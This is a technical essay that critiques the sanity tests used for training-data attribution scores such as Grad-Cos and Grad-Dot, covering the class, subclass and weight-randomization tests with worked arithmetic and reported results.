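A score can still legitimately use the label, because deleting a training example also deletes its label, and the effect on the model depends on both the input and the label. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this to find mislabelled data. A mislabelled example tends to have a strongly negative score with correct examples of its true class, which a score that ignored labels could not detect. The problem is only with the class test, which checks whether two labels agree when the gradient scores already contain both.

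### An untrained network

Before training, a ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1. If the probabilities are exactly equal, every residual has −0.9 at the label and 0.1 in the other nine places. For two examples with the same label, the dot product of the residuals is

0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90.

For two examples with different labels it is

2 × (−0.9 × 0.1) + 8 × 0.1² = −0.10.

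Every residual has the same length, √0.9, so the cosine between two residuals is 1 if their labels match and −1/9 if they don't.

| Classes | Dot product, same label | Dot product, different labels | Cosine, same label | Cosine, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 1 | −1/9 |

Last-layer Grad-Cos multiplies this number by the cosine of the features. With ten classes, a training example scores cos(h, h′) if it has the same label as the test input and −cos(h, h′)/9 otherwise. If all the feature cosines are positive, every same-label example outranks every other example, and the score passes on every input. ReLU networks come close to meeting this condition automatically, because their activations are never negative. A weaker condition is also enough. Since a cosine is never below −1, an example with a different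 label can't score above 1/9, so the score passes if even one same-label example has a feature cosine above 1/9.

A real untrained network gives slightly more probability to some class, possibly the same one for every input. This doesn't lower the pass rate, because the test compares the top example's class with the class the model predicts. If the network predicts "ship" for every image, Grad-Cos returns a training image of a ship each time and passes, even though the network's accuracy is about 10%.

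The calculation covers only the last layer, but there is some evidence on whole networks. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) measures whether a small gradient step on one image lowers the loss on another, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and its sign. In a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, a step at initialization lowered the loss only on images of the same class. The paper suggests that images of a class share crude features such as overall brightness. The label term predicts the same pattern even if the images have nothing in common.

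The match is imperfect because the arithmetic predicts a weak negative alignment between classes, while Fort and colleagues found no consistent alignment. Their experiment also can't separate the two explanations. Assigning the labels at random before computing the gradients could separate them. If the label term is responsible, the alignment will follow the random labels.

### What training adds to the residual

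Training changes the residuals, but the cosine ignores any change in their length. Suppose the model gives each example's label the probability α and splits the rest evenly over the other C − 1 classes. The residual is then (1 − α) times a fixed vector with −1 at the label and 1/(C − 1) elsewhere. Changing α changes the residual's length but not its direction, so the cosine is 1 for two examples with the same label and −1/(C − 1) for two with different labels, just as in the untrained network. What the model has learned can therefore affect the residual cosine only through how it divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes, for example by giving cats more "dog" than "ship".

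Nguyen and colleagues make the same even-split assumption and conclude that gradients from different classes become more perpendicular as the model grows more confident. Their formula for different labels, −C(1 − α)²/(C − 1)², shrinks to zero. But the formula for equal labels and the squared lengths of the residuals contain the same factor (1 − α)², so the dot products shrink while the angles between the residuals stay the same. If the gradients do become more perpendicular, the cause must be the features or an uneven spread of errors.

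Hanawa and colleagues attributed Grad-Cos's success to the residual. For each test image on their small CIFAR-10 network, they randomly drew one training image of the same class and one of a different class, then computed both Grad-Cos and the cosine of the residuals alone. The residual cosine separated the same-class pairs from the other-class pairs, and they concluded that it is essential in deep networks as well as in logistic regression. This result is also a reason to doubt that we can learn much about the model from the pass rate.

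Their logistic regressions give a rough idea of how much the residual contributes, because Grad-Cos there is the residual cosine times the cosine of the raw inputs, apart from a small correction for the bias weights. The raw-input cosine alone passed the test on 26% of CIFAR-10 inputs and 51% of AGNews inputs, while Grad-Cos passed on 100% of both. When all ten top examples had to have the right class, the raw-input cosine passed on only 0% and 2%, and Grad-Cos still passed on 100%, so nearly all of its success comes from the residual, which contains the label.

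A similar effect occurs in language models, which have no class labels but whose training loss depends on the answer text. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* reports that gradients align when two question sets share an answer format, such as a choice among four options, but barely align when the same questions come in different kinds of format.

### The label-only score

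The extreme case is a score that gives 1 to every training example whose label matches the predicted class and 0 to the rest. By construction, it passes the identical-class test on every input, and it passes the top-10 version as long as each class has at least ten examples. It beats even Grad-Cos on this test. But it uses only the model's predicted class, so it would score 500 cat examples equally even if some mattered more than others.

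A less obvious version is to restrict any score's ranking to training examples of the predicted class. Raw-pixel distance with this filter would pass every time. Some methods have a similar filter built in. DualView, from Yolcu and colleagues, replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on the training examples near the boundary between classes. DualView scores each training example by multiplying its coefficient in that classifier by the dot product of its features and the test input's features. The coefficient is never negative for examples of the class being explained and never positive for the others. If the features are non-negative, no example of another class can score above zero, so DualView will pass whenever at least one example of the right class has a positive score. This may be a sensible way to explain a classifier, but the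 pass rate is then partly due to the formula.

A high pass rate should be compared with that of the label-only score, which is 1.00, and with that of the same method on an untrained network. The 1/C baseline from random picks is too weak for any score that has access to the labels.

### A correct score that fails

The test also goes wrong in the other direction. Suppose the model gives a test image probability 0.45 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.40 for ship, so it predicts cat and ship is a close second. Two training images have the same feature dot product with the test image. One is a dog for which the model gives ship most of the probability, and the other is a cat that the model fits well.

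| Training example | Residual | Dot product with (−0.55, 0.15, 0.40) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, badly fitted | 0.05, −0.60, 0.55 | 0.1025 | 0.18 |
| Cat, well fitted | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0165 | 0.97 |

Grad-Dot ranks the dog first and fails the test, while Grad-Cos ranks the cat first and passes. But to first order, a training step on the dog lowers the loss on the test image about six times as much as a step on the cat. Training on the dog teaches the model not to predict "ship" for images with these features, and "ship" is the main rival to "cat" for the test image. A step on the cat has little effect because the model already fits it.

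The first-order effect is an approximation, but this example is small enough to check it exactly. Here the step changes only the last layer, and the feature dot product is 1. The table gives the actual fall in the test loss after one step on each image.

| Step size | Step on the dog | Step on the cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 2 | −0.138 (the loss rises) | 0.033 |

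With a small step, the dog helps more, as Grad-Dot predicts. At a step size of 1 the two help almost equally, and at 2 the step on the dog overshoots and pushes the test image towards "dog". Whether Grad-Dot gives the right answer therefore depends on how small real training steps are.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up an example's Grad-Dot score, multiplied by the step size, over the training steps that used it. This sum approximates how much those steps changed the test loss, and the errors seem to be small enough, at least in the one case where someone checked carefully. For 100 MNIST test digits, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues compared the predicted change in loss at each update with the actual change and found a correlation of 0.978. The network had 240,000 weights, and they used lower learning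 rates than usual to reduce noise, which also makes the approximation more accurate. They call training examples that lower the test loss "proponents" and those that raise it "opponents", and the definition doesn't require a proponent to have the same label as the test input.

The example shows only that a score can measure its target perfectly and still fail on one input, so one such failure doesn't prove an error. It doesn't justify the outliers that came up for almost every test input in the experiments of Hanawa and colleagues.

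Dividing out the gradient's length can also make a score worse at finding mislabelled examples. Nguyen and colleagues changed the labels of 20% of the examples in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and used several scores to find the changed ones. Grad-Cos did worse than their class-based versions of the other scores when they inspected 15% or more of the data. They attribute this to mislabelled examples having unusually long gradients, since a cosine ignores length.

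### The case for the test

Hanawa and colleagues designed the class test for explanations that have to convince a user, not as a measure of influence, and they say explicitly that other kinds of explanation need other scores. People often justify decisions by precedent, and a precedent with a different outcome doesn't justify the decision. A user who sees the dog from the example above would need to be told that the model learned from it what ships don't look like. Without that explanation, the dog looks like a mistake by the model, and Hanawa and colleagues' argument from algorithm aversion applies.

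I think this is a good reason to show users a same-class example, but a weaker reason to choose an attribution method by its pass rate, since filtering by class gives every method a perfect pass rate. Bacha and George cite the three tests as ensuring that the most influential examples Grad-Cos finds are also meaningful to people. That is a fair reading of the class test as far as meaningfulness goes, but the test can't show whether the examples are the most influential ones.

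The argument from trust also has a drawback that Hanawa and colleagues don't discuss. In a 2003 study they cite, by Pádraig Cunningham and colleagues, users had more confidence in predictions when they saw similar cases than when they saw the contributing features. More confidence is only good if the prediction is right. With Grad-Cos on the classifier that got only 35% of its images right, a user would have seen equally reassuring labels next to right and wrong answers. The last-layer cosine fails the test more often, but it tends to fail where the network mixes up classes, and there a neighbour with a different label might be a useful warning.

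## Does the top example share the hidden subclass?

A score that uses the training label can pass the identical-class test without comparing the inputs. The identical-subclass test prevents this by checking whether the test input and its top-ranked training example share a subclass that the training labels don't show. Hanawa and colleagues ran it in four steps.

1. Assign each original class at random to one of two new classes, A and B. With CIFAR-10, A might contain airplanes, cats, dogs, ships and trucks.
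2. Train a model to tell A from B.
3. Sample 500 test inputs that the model classifies correctly.
4. Find the top-scored training example for each of them and check whether it has the same original class. A cat passes with another cat and fails with a ship, although both are in A.

The test has to exclude misclassified inputs because no sensible score could pass on them. If the model puts a cat in B, the examples that explain the decision should come from B, which contains no cats.

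The classes are merged at random so that the result doesn't depend on one way of grouping them. With a fixed split, such as animals and vehicles, scores that happened to suit the split would look better than they are. Hanawa and colleagues concede that some users would accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, but argue that people group things differently, so only an example from the same subclass will convince everyone. Random merging weakens the link between the experiment and this argument, because nobody has a mental category that covers cats and ships.

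### Does the model separate the subclasses at all?

The test works only if a model trained on A and B still represents cats and ships differently. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that any explanation will fail otherwise. That is slightly too strong, because a score that compares raw pixels doesn't use the model and might pass anyway. In that case, the test would penalize the scores that describe the model correctly.

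Hanawa and colleagues checked the assumption that the models capture the subclasses by plotting the activations of all hidden layers with UMAP, which draws long vectors as points in a plane, keeping neighbours together where possible. The subclasses formed fairly clear clusters on MNIST and TREC, but on CIFAR-10 and AGNews the clusters had no clear boundaries. They concluded that the models capture the subclasses, though perhaps not perfectly.

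This is weak evidence, because an untrained network might produce similar plots. The activations include those of the early layers, which stay close to the input, and handwritten digits cluster fairly well even as raw pixels. The check also can't cover the logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers and make up six of the 13 settings. For CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues don't say which labels they used for the first round of training, on the whole training set. If they used the original ten, the networks had already learned the subclasses that the test is supposed to hide.

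### Two chance levels

As in the class test, random picks pass at a rate of 1/C for C original classes of equal size, and Yolcu and colleagues use the same baseline here. The label-only score does better, because it always returns an example with the right merged label. Suppose A contains a of the C classes. A test input belongs to A with probability a/C, and a random example from A then matches its subclass with probability 1/a. Multiplying the two gives 1/C. Class B contributes another 1/C in the same way, so the label-only score passes at a rate of

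2/C,

however the classes are split. That is 0.2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.5 for AGNews and Vehicle, which have only four classes each.

The cosine of the residuals is such a score here, because with only two labels it is always 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't, whatever probabilities the model gives. Hanawa and colleagues report that the residual cosine alone passed the subclass test at around the chance level, which was the only possible result with two classes. They conjecture that Grad-Cos needs the rest of the gradient to work.

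### The 2021 results

The table gives the pass rates for the seven neural networks. The two chance levels assume equal class sizes, which is only roughly true for TREC.

| Network | Random picks | Label-only | Raw-input cosine | Last-layer cosine | All-layer cosine | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
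| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle, MLP | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Segment, MLP | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Grad-Cos beat the label-only score in every case, but it was no longer close to perfect. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, it passed the class test on 99% of inputs, but its top example came from the wrong subclass for about half of them. The stricter version, which requires all ten top examples to share the input's subclass, shows how weak the evidence behind a pass can be. Grad-Cos passed it on 86% of inputs for the MNIST network, 6% for MobileNetV2 and 1% for the small CIFAR-10 network.

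Grad-Dot does about as well as a label-only score, which ignores the inputs. Their pass rates were within 0.09 of each other in nine of the 13 settings, and the exceptions were the MNIST and TREC models. With two classes, Grad-Dot usually finds an example with the right merged label, but because it favours examples with large gradients, it tends to return the same few outliers whatever the subclass of the test input. On AGNews, its pass rate of 0.50 is twice that of random picks, but picking at random among articles with the right merged label would do as well.

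The influence function averaged 0.31 over 12 settings, slightly below the roughly 0.34 that the label-only score would average. The Fisher kernel averaged 0.18, close to the 0.17 of random picks.

### How far do the raw inputs get?

On MNIST, cosine similarity between raw pixels, which uses no model, passed the test on 95% of inputs, compared with 89% for cosine similarity in the network's last layer. Raw-input cosine also did well on Segment (92%) and TREC (82%). Averaged over all seven networks, raw-input and last-layer cosine both passed on about 63% to 64% of inputs, so by this measure the trained networks' last layers were no better than the raw inputs at finding the subclass.

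Logistic regression makes the problem worse. If we ignore the bias weights, Grad-Cos is the cosine of the inputs times the cosine of the residuals, which is always 1 or −1 for these models. It therefore equals cos(x, x′) for examples with the same merged label and −cos(x, x′) for the rest. Unless some inputs have negative cosine similarity, Grad-Cos is a raw-input comparison restricted to one label, and any other weights that led to the same prediction would give the same ranking.

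The pass rates of the logistic regressions can therefore serve as a baseline for the networks.

| Dataset | Raw-input cosine | Grad-Cos, logistic regression (raw-input cosine plus the label) | Grad-Cos, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.43 and 0.54 |
| TREC | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| AGNews | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
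| Segment | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which Grad-Cos did better with a neural network than with the logistic regression baseline, and for the small network the gain was just 0.04. The comparison isn't exact, because each model is tested only on the inputs it classifies correctly, and logistic regression classifies only 71% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Still, a high subclass pass rate on MNIST, Segment or TREC is almost no evidence that a score reflects what the network learned. CIFAR-10 is a better test because pixel similarity fails there.

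### The last layer and the layers before it

With MobileNetV2, last-layer cosine passed the class test on 100% of inputs and the subclass test on 32%. The class test uses a model trained on all ten classes, while the subclass test uses one trained on two. The networks are the same size and the images are the same, so the labels are the most likely cause of the drop.

The last hidden layer feeds a linear classifier, which only needs the features of all A images to lie on one side of a boundary to separate A from B. Once the network classifies both cats and ships as A, training doesn't push their features apart. The earlier layers have to detect the edges, textures and shapes that identify the object. For the same network, all-layer cosine, which compares the activations of every hidden layer, passed on 71% of inputs and raw pixels passed on 29%, so the useful layers must have been those between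 the pixels and the last hidden layer.

Grad-Cos lies between the two at 54%, and the form of the gradient offers a plausible reason. In a fully connected layer, the gradient is the product of the incoming activations h and an error signal δ that backpropagation sends down from the output. The dot product of two gradients is therefore a sum over layers,

⟨g, g′⟩ = Σₗ ⟨δₗ, δ′ₗ⟩ · ⟨hₗ, h′ₗ⟩,

and convolutional layers add a sum over image positions. Each layer's activations count, but the error signals weight them, and those signals start from a residual that contains only the merged label. If the upper layers contribute most of the gradient's length, Grad-Cos will behave more like last-layer cosine.

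All-layer cosine beat Grad-Cos on four of the seven networks and had a slightly higher average (0.74 against 0.72). Hanawa and colleagues report Grad-Cos ahead, 0.753 to 0.738, because the Grad-Cos average also includes the six logistic regressions, for which all-layer cosine doesn't exist. They recommend Grad-Cos because it was the only score to do well on all three tests, but the subclass results on neural networks don't by themselves support that choice.

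Yolcu and colleagues found the same weakness in the last layer with other networks and methods. Their gradient score ranks training examples by the cosine between gradients of class scores, taken over all the weights. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a compressed version of those gradients, it passed the class test on 86.8% of inputs, the same share as their own DualView method, which uses only last-layer features. On the subclass test, the gradient score passed on 84.1% and DualView on 48.6%. Representer point selection, an older method that also multiplies last-layer features, reached 35.8%. On MNIST, the gradient score reached 97.5% and DualView 66.3%. These last-layer methods use dot products, so feature length may explain part of their gap with the gradient score.

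### Does neural collapse explain it?

The idea that late layers lose within-class differences has a well-studied extreme form. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse, which sets in when training continues after a network fits all its training examples. The last-layer features of training examples with the same label shrink towards a single point. The usual measure is

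NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where C is the number of classes in training, Σ_W is the covariance of the features around their own class's mean, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse means NC₁ = 0. All the training examples in A would then have identical features, last-layer cosine would score them equally, and it would become a label-only score with a subclass pass rate of 0.2. MobileNetV2's 0.32 is not far from that.

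Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested what collapse does to hidden subclasses, using a set-up much like the subclass test's. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as cat with ship and airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, as expected. But each cluster contained two smaller ones matching the original classes, and these remained after 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

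They then measured how much subclass information was left. Within each merged class, they split the training features into two clusters without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the resulting clusters. It assigned over 93% of the test images to the correct one of the ten original classes, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Subclass information can therefore remain in a last layer that has collapsed by the usual measure.

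The two findings are compatible because NC₁ compares the spread within a merged class with the distance between merged classes, whereas a ranking depends only on order. If a cat's features have a cosine of 0.9999 with another cat's and 0.9998 with a ship's, the features have almost collapsed, but the other cat still ranks first. Last-layer cosine can therefore pass the subclass test even when features have almost collapsed. It fails when the remaining differences depend more on, say, lighting or pose than on the subclass. A linear classifier can also pick out the few directions in which cats and ships differ, while a cosine gives every direction the same weight.

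Yang and colleagues found the finer clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older type of convolutional network, and the learning rate and weight decay also affected how clear the clusters were. They didn't test MobileNetV2, which may be closer to VGG. Collapse is an even less convincing explanation for the small CIFAR-10 network, whose last-layer cosine had almost the same pass rate, 0.33. That network has only 12,000 weights and was right on 84% of the merged test images, so it probably never fitted its training data well enough for collapse to begin. Its last layer holds just 16 numbers per image, which leaves little room for details that the classifier doesn't need.

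Training length matters too. In the ResNet-18, the features first clustered by original class and later by merged label. Last-layer cosine should therefore do better on the subclass test with a network stopped early than with the same network trained to the end, even if both have the same accuracy. The test looks for neighbours of test inputs, and it's unclear how far collapse affects those inputs. Yang and colleagues cite a paper by Like Hui and colleagues that found collapse only on the training set, and one by Tomer Galanti and colleagues that found it on test inputs and even on new classes.

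Yang and colleagues prove that the subclasses stay apart in a simplified case. The data come from four Gaussian clusters, two per label, and the network has one hidden layer. After training by gradient descent, two examples from the same cluster have much closer hidden features than two examples from different clusters with the same label. The theorem needs very high-dimensional data. In their example, the number of training examples is d^0.32 for d-dimensional inputs, or about 83 examples for a million dimensions. The theorem shows that the separation can arise from the structure of the inputs alone, but it gives little guidance on real image networks.

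### Natural subclasses

Subclasses are easier to tell apart when classes are merged at random. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are officially divided into 20 groups of five related classes. In a group of vehicles, the network's features separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from bicycles and motorcycles, but mixed up bicycles with motorcycles. In a group of invertebrates, they mixed up crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the features separated the subclasses much better.

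This is because a network with cats in A and dogs in B has to learn the difference between them, so it can also tell both from most other things. If all animals are in one class, it doesn't have to learn these differences. A score that passes the test with random groups may therefore fail it with the hierarchy of animals and vehicles that Hanawa and colleagues use to motivate the test, and the failure could correctly reflect the model. If the network doesn't distinguish crabs from lobsters, a faithful score needn't rank one above the other.

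Natural subclasses also differ in difficulty. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), which looks for hidden subclasses to improve a classifier's accuracy on the worst of them, points out that this difference can reveal them. Suppose a class consists of two equally large subclasses, and the model classifies 95% of one and 60% of the other correctly. Then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, of its errors in that class come from the harder subclass. A score that favours high-loss examples, such as Grad-Dot, would then often pass the test on inputs from the harder subclass without measuring their similarity to any training example. It would return the same examples for inputs from the easier subclass and fail the test there.

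The test is still used, mostly with artificial groups. The quanda documentation offers ready-made subclass benchmarks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and AWA2. AWA2 contains only animal photos, so even random groups will often put similar classes together, which probably makes it a harder test than CIFAR-10. According to the documentation, only scores based on similarity should be expected to pass, so the influence function would not have to.

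For language models, *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) replaces the merged classes with categories already in the data. In FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks, the category is the type of task. In Tulu, a mixture of such collections, it is the source dataset. In SafeRLHF, which contains harmful and harmless answers, it is a safety label. The paper compares its own method, AirRep, with LoGra and GTE-Small. AirRep learns text representations for attribution, LoGra uses compressed gradients, and GTE-Small is an off-the-shelf text embedding model with no access to the model under study.

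On FLAN, AirRep matched the category for 86% of the test examples, LoGra for 72% and GTE-Small for 51%. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small did best, followed by AirRep and then LoGra at 78%. The paper attributes AirRep's second place to the lack of harmful content in its training data. But as with the raw pixels on MNIST, GTE-Small's first place implies that matching the category is no evidence that a score reflects the model if the text alone reveals the category.

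## Which scores stay the same when the weights are randomized?

A score can do well on the class tests and still be unrelated to the network it is meant to explain, as raw pixels did on MNIST. The weight-randomization test checks for this in four steps.

1. Train the model, and build a second network with the same architecture and random weights.
2. Pick a test input and compute the score of every training example with the trained model.
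3. Compute the scores again with the untrained network.
4. Rank the training examples by each set of scores, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

Hanawa and colleagues averaged the correlation over their test inputs and repetitions. This average is 1 for a score that ignores the weights and should be near zero for a score that depends on what the model learned.

### Spearman correlation

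The Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, applied to ranks in place of the values themselves. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of ranked examples and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of example i. Here is a made-up case with five training examples.

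| Training example | Score, trained | Rank | Score, untrained | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.31 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.70 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.40 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 4 | 0.12 | 5 | 1 |
| E | −0.20 | 5 | 0.22 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The scores themselves are quite different, but ρ depends only on their order. If the untrained network's ranks for the five examples had been 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, the sum would have been 20 and the correlation 0.

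With only five examples, a rank correlation of 0.8 could occur by chance, since 8 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that high. For unrelated rankings, the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five examples and 0.013 for the 5,500 training images of the MNIST models.

The correlation covers the whole list, but a user sees only the top of it. Suppose a share p of the training examples comes first in both rankings, and the order is otherwise random. The expected correlation is then 3p(1 − p). If the trained and untrained networks produce the same top ten out of 5,500 images and the rankings are otherwise unrelated, the expected correlation is about 0.005. The score would easily pass the test, although the user would see the same ten images with or without training. Counting the images that appear in both top tens would reveal the problem,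 but Hanawa and colleagues report only the correlation over the whole list.

Spearman correlation can also be too high. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-type models by marking the inputs that mattered, does not use it because most entries in its maps are almost zero and would raise the correlation "in a meaningless way".

### The original test on saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in two ways. In cascading randomization, they re-initialized the top layer, then the top two, and so on down to the input, and recomputed the saliency map at each stage. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages. In independent randomization, they re-initialized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

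The plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels changed when the weights were randomized, as it should. GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to highlight regions of the image, also changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed whichever layers were randomized. On a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays, its maps from the trained and fully randomized versions were virtually indistinguishable.

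Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the input and multiplies the average by the input. Adebayo and colleagues got different results for the same maps depending on whether they counted the sign of each pixel's value. The correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs, but with the signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) cites this case in arguing that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the weights.

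Scores can stay the same because part of the explanation comes straight from the input. Multiplying an image by a random gradient still gives something that looks like the image, particularly if the background is zero, as in MNIST. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar effect with LIME and KernelSHAP, which score patches of an image. After full randomization, the Spearman correlation of their maps was low, but a measure of visual structure was still about 0.86 on two networks. Both methods cut the image into patches without using the network, so the patch outlines stay the same when the weights change.

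Adebayo and colleagues' companion test randomizes the training labels instead of the weights. They trained the same architecture on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network. The network trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance on new images, so it can't have learned any real relation between images and classes. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits, and the integrated-gradients maps still showed the shape of the input.

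### Neither refinement has reached training-data attribution

No published study seems to apply layer-by-layer randomization or the shuffled-label test to attribution scores. Hanawa and colleagues randomized all the weights at once.

Randomizing one layer at a time would show which part of the network each score depends on. A last-layer cosine doesn't use the output weights, so randomizing only those would leave it the same. A gradient score would change because the error signal starts at the output.

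The shuffled-label test is harder to transfer. A gradient score depends on the training example's label, so shuffling the labels would change the ranking even if the network stayed the same. For the same reason, a score that used only the labels would pass the test. The test would be more informative for representation scores, which can change only if the network does.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, computed attribution scores on randomly initialized networks to avoid having to train a network first. They therefore compared the scores with the results of retraining, not with the scores of a trained network.

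### The results for attribution scores

The table gives the average correlations that Hanawa and colleagues found on their seven neural networks, along with their verdicts.

| Network | Last-layer distance | Last-layer cosine | Last-layer dot product | All-layer distance | All-layer cosine | All-layer dot product | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
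| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Vehicle, MLP | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.85 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Segment, MLP | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
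| Verdict | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The raw-input scores have a correlation of 1.00 in every case because they don't use the weights. The correlations for the influence function, relative influence and the Fisher kernel stayed within 0.06 of zero, so all five gradient scores passed. The entries for the influence function and the Fisher kernel on MobileNetV2 are hard to interpret, because Hanawa and colleagues say they didn't examine those two scores on that network.

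The dot product on Vehicle is the most extreme case, with a correlation of 0.85 in the last layer and 0.97 over all layers. Cosine on the same activations gave about zero. Length is probably the cause again. If the inputs all point in roughly the same direction, a dot product mostly ranks the training examples by length, and inputs with large values tend to produce long activation vectors whatever the weights are. The 0.85 has a standard deviation of 0.33, which is large for a number that can't exceed 1. For example, nine runs at 0.96 and one at −0.14 would give this mean and standard deviation.

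### Why the gradient scores are so close to zero

The gradient results are somewhat closer to zero than expected. Grad-Cos tends to rank training examples with the test input's label first whether or not the network is trained. If the test input had the same label in both runs, the same tenth of the MNIST training set would come first in both rankings. By the formula above, the correlation would then be about 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, or 0.56 with four equal classes. But every Grad-Cos correlation was within 0.07 of zero in all 13 settings.

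The test input's label probably changed between the two runs, because that label is the class the model predicts, and an untrained network's prediction is little better than a guess. Hanawa and colleagues write only that the second ranking is defined "accordingly", which could well mean using the untrained network's own prediction as the label.

In that case, the two labels match for about one MNIST input in ten. For the others, the two rankings put different classes first, and the expected correlation is −3p², or −0.03. The average over all inputs is 0.1 × 0.27 − 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.

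A label-only score can pass by the same arithmetic. With ten equal classes, its two rankings have a correlation of 1 if the predictions match and −1/9 if they don't, which also averages to zero. If the test label were fixed, the correlation would always be 1 and the score would fail. The near-zero figures for gradient scores may therefore reflect little more than the two networks predicting different classes. Repeating the test with a fixed label would show whether this is the case and requires no extra training.

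### Why untrained layers keep the geometry of the inputs

Representation scores don't use the test label, so their correlations need a different explanation. A layer with random weights preserves how close any two inputs are. Each unit computes a random weighted sum, so similar inputs get similar sums, and the random differences average out over many units.

For a wide ReLU layer with independent Gaussian weights and no bias, there is an exact formula. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine between their activations approaches

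(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

as the layer gets wider. This always falls as θ grows, so the closest training example before the layer is still the closest one after it.

| Cosine of the inputs | After one random layer | After ten random layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.87 |

The order stays the same through all ten layers, but the differences shrink. The cosines of the last two pairs differ by 0.29 after one layer and by less than 0.03 after ten. In a real network with few units per layer, random variation can easily be larger than that and change the order. Early layers and wide networks therefore preserve the geometry of the inputs best.

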